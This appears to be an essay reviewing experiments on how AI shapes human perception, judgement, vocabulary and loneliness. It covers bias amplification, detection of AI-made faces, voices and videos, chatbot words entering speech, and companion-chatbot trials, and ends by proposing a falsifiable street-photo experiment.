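| What might change | A claim that data could refute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches people | Most new pictures in people's feeds are AI-made | A random sample of feeds contains few |
| What they perceive and judge | People who work with a biased AI stay biased without it | They later judge as other people do |
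| How they express themselves | People use a chatbot's favourite words in unscripted speech | Those words rise no faster than comparable ones |
| What they feel | Daily chats with an AI make people less lonely | Loneliness falls as much without the AI |

### Judgements after working with a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about judgement, from a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, people saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A program trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and a program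 that can't find a clear pattern can score well by favouring the more common answer.

Another 50 people then worked with this program. In each round they gave an answer, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before working with the program, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. While they worked with it, an average of 56.3 percent of their first answers were "more sad", rising to 61.4 percent in the last block of rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's, so they were doing more than copying it.

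People who worked with human partners showed no significant change. The two groups aren't fully comparable, though, because the human partners were less biased than the AI, answering "more sad" about 55 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot therefore also misled some people about whether their partner was an AI or human. People who believed they were working with an AI changed their answer after about a third of disagreements, whether the answers came from an AI or from people. People who believed their partner was human changed their answer after 17 percent of disagreements when the answers came from the AI, and 11 percent when they came from people. Both the AI's answers and the AI label made people more biased over time.

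In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average bias toward overestimating from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

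The last experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. After viewing some of them, 100 people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns, the rate went from 28 to 27 percent. This shows that the pictures affected people's choices, but ordinary photographs of white male managers might have had the same effect.

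These experiments measure a short-term influence, since Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long it lasted. They also don't show that the faces came to look sadder, because the faces may have looked the same to people who had learned to answer "sad" when in doubt.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports successfully repeating its first experiment with about twice as many people. Simulated AI recommendations pulled people's choices towards or away from gender stereotypes, depending on how the recommendations were biased. But the study measured choices while people were getting the recommendations, so it doesn't show that the influence lasts.

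In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified 60 images of tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI, and then 25 without it. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that people kept making the AI's mistakes after the help stopped. Among 175 students in the first new experiment, those who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time picked up less of its bias than those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning also reduced the bias in a second experiment with 198 people. In a third, with 243, people who had AI help still made more errors after it stopped than people who had worked alone throughout, but the design included no test weeks later.

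### Telling AI-made media from real media

Mistakes about whether a face, voice or video is real are easy to count because each judgement is either right or wrong. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed 110 people real photographs and matching faces of invented people made with ChatGPT. People were right only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They correctly identified about 62 percent of the real photographs but only about 20 percent of the AI-made faces.

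Results vary widely with the material. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of more than 50,000 people, who correctly identified about three-quarters of AI-made and real pictures. In another study it cites, people correctly classified 48 percent of faces without training and 59 percent after learning what flaws to look for. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time and identified AI voices as AI only about 60 percent of the time.

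Earlier experiments had found that some AI-made faces seem more human than real ones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect in voices.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people, who correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-made 60 percent of the time. Viewers recognised 79 percent of the clips that a program had animated from a still image as AI-made, but only 43 percent of those it had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers lean towards assuming that videos are synthetic. The study's overall figures don't support this, because viewers answered "AI" for about 47 percent of the clips, and half were AI-made.

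Accuracy alone can't show whether people have become more suspicious. Suppose two viewers each watch 100 AI-made and 100 real clips.

| | AI-made clips called AI | Real clips called AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting viewer | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| Suspicious viewer | 80 | 40 | 70% |

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a viewer's ability to tell AI-made clips from real ones and their readiness to answer "AI". It converts the percentage of each kind of clip that the viewer calls AI into a position on a bell curve, z, and measures ability as z(AI-made clips called AI) − z(real clips called AI). For the trusting viewer this is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, and for the suspicious viewer 0.84 − (−0.25), also about 1.1. They tell the clips apart equally well, but the suspicious viewer calls twice as many real clips AI. If AI makes people distrust what they see, trusting viewers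 should start to answer like suspicious ones.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used this method with 973 American adults, who each watched 18 videos of everyday scenes. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, with an ability score of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. On average, they had predicted their own accuracy almost perfectly. But when they imagined 100 Americans ranked by skill, they placed themselves about 13 places too high. Those who were too sure of their answers were more willing to share the videos.

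These experiments show what people can distinguish on one occasion, and so how easily AI-made media could mislead them, but none measures a change over time. Kramer and colleagues come closest, because they reused real photographs from an earlier study. People recognised 51 percent of these photographs as real in the earlier study and 58 percent in the new one. This is the opposite of what growing distrust would produce, but the two groups saw the photographs alongside different fakes, which may explain the difference.

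### Words that spread from chatbots to people

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", and researchers can track those words in other people's writing and speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. The estimate measures what reaches readers rather than changes in the writers' own vocabulary, because a scientist can paste in "delve" without ever using it in conversation.

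Unscripted speech is better evidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found weaker traces of language models in conference talks than in written abstracts. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since expanded their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 737,083 hours of podcasts, with episodes up to April 2026. They compared each word with a mixture of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted.

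By the end of the data, "delve" had fallen to 15 percent below the prediction, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their predictions. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose after the release and 8 fell, though many of these changes were too small to be sure of.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate analysis of unscripted speech, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words but no significant rise in "delve". It did not estimate how usage would have changed without ChatGPT, so it couldn't rule out that the words were becoming fashionable anyway.

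Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that chatbots can cause such changes, but it tested whether they lasted for only three minutes. The podcast data show that some changes lasted for years across a population, but don't track individual speakers.

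Even a lasting change in vocabulary isn't necessarily a change in perception. Someone who starts saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" may notice the same things about other people's work as before.

### Chatbots, loneliness and well-being

Several trials have randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and then asked how they felt. The largest is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it encourage a relationship with its user more or less strongly, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot, Replika, with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors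 Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using ChatGPT. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes a trial by the university's researchers that compared a chatbot with a human stranger.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Friendlier and more distant chatbots | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
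| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika and word games | No significant difference in social health or relationships |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Voice and text, with different topics | Voice users slightly less lonely, but not among heavy users |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | A chatbot, a fellow student and a diary | Only those who texted a student became less lonely |

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that in the UBC study, loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted each other. It fell by about 2 percent among those who used the chatbot, the same as among those who wrote one sentence a day in a diary. Without the diary group, readers might have attributed the 2 percent drop to the chatbot.

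Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether the slight fall in loneliness came from the conversations or from something else, such as the holidays. They also found that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

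Some results are more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, about as much as a human stranger did. It also notes that in one trial of daily texting, the human partners had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage. Both findings could be true, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a fortnight later. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that the friendlier chatbots improved people's mood more than the distant ones did, but that this benefit shrank over the month.

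Smaller studies leave more room for doubt. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* compared friendly AI chats with keeping a journal and mostly found no difference. Self-esteem fell after the chats and rose after journaling, but another study should test this exploratory finding. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials totaling 190 people and found no significant effect on loneliness. Its margin of error included both a very large benefit and a large harm, so we can conclude little from it. By contrast, the month-long British trial was precise enough to rule out all but small differences between friendlier and more distant chatbots.

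Studies of longer use have different weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose how much to chat.

The clearest change in the British trial was in how people thought about AI. On average they still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but people with the friendlier chatbots placed theirs about 14 points nearer the friend end of a 100-point scale than people with the distant ones did. After a month of daily chats, they also scored about 5 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues measured the shift when the month of daily chats ended, so we don't know whether it lasted.

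### Why reports of experience are hard to compare

When two people say they "often" feel left out, one may mean once a week and the other every day. Random assignment deals with much of this problem, because each group will contain a similar mix of people who use "often" strictly or loosely. But random assignment doesn't help if the chatbot changes how people use the word. Someone who spends a month with a companion that always listens may start to expect more from friends and rate the same friendships lower. We couldn't tell from the lower score whether the person felt lonelier or had raised their standard.

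Comparisons over many years are harder still. Even if people answered the same question in 2025 and 2035, the meaning of "talking to someone" might have changed, because some of them would count an AI.

People are also unreliable at reporting changes in themselves. Most players in the picture game didn't notice the chatbot's choice of words, and people in the dot experiment underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Those reports reflect what people believed about Replika's influence, which may differ from how their relationships changed.

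Behaviour can serve as a check on people's reports of their feelings, though it can't fully replace them. Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial, and 44 percent did. Those people had reported more sadness about conversations ending than the rest had (66 points out of 100 against 36), so the two measures support each other. But the friendlier chatbots as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the distant ones, and some people may have said goodbye only out of politeness.

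### A test the proposal could fail

One testable version of the theory of mediation is that people who let an AI describe their surroundings will keep noticing what it used to point out, even after they stop using it.

Researchers could recruit enough adults that 900 would finish the study, and randomly assign them to three equal groups. Everyone would look at photographs of streets for ten minutes each weekday for eight weeks. One group would also read AI-written descriptions that always start with hazards, such as broken paving or a fast car. Another would read descriptions written by people, with the same emphasis on hazards. The third would get no descriptions.

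Everyone would take the same kind of test before the study, at the end and three months later. They would see new photographs for two seconds each, without descriptions, and answer questions about what was in them. Under a formula fixed in advance, each person's score would be the percentage of hazards they noticed, such as broken paving, minus the percentage of ordinary details they noticed, such as shops and trees. The score wouldn't depend on anyone's account of their own experience, because the answers could be checked against the photographs.

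Suppose the AI group's average score rises by 10 points between the first test and the last, while the group without descriptions gains 1 point, a difference of 9 points. If people's changes in score have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error with 300 people in each group is about 3 points. The true difference is then probably between 6 and 12 points, which would be good evidence of a lasting change.

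The researchers should also decide beforehand how small a difference would count against the claim, say anything under 5 points. If the groups differ by only 1 point after three months, the likely range is about −2 to 4, which is entirely below 5, so the claim has failed for this kind of use. If the groups differ at eight weeks but not at three months, the influence was temporary. If the people who read human descriptions change as much as the AI group, descriptions change what people notice regardless of whether an AI or a person writes them.

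A failure wouldn't refute McLuhan, because his followers could say that the important effects lie elsewhere or take decades. The study also couldn't show how AI changes a whole society, because once nearly everyone uses AI or talks to people who do, no unaffected group is left for comparison.

### Measurable, but about different things

Researchers can test narrow claims about perception by comparing people with other people, so they don't need a task that is fair to both a person and a program. But the evidence for lasting effects is still much weaker than the evidence from AI capability tests. A computer-checked proof of an open problem establishes that a machine can solve that problem, but nobody has yet shown that a bias learned from an AI lasts a month.

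Whether AI has made our experience of the world better or worse overall is about as hard to measure as whether machines have surpassed human intelligence. We would have to decide how much weight to give attention, trust and loneliness, just as we have to weight the abilities that make up intelligence.

Describing AI by its effects on perception therefore doesn't make the claim that machines will surpass human intelligence more precise, because it leads us to measure changes in people rather than the abilities of machines. If the street experiment found a large and lasting effect, we would know that AI descriptions can train people's attention, but not whether the AI was better than people at spotting hazards.
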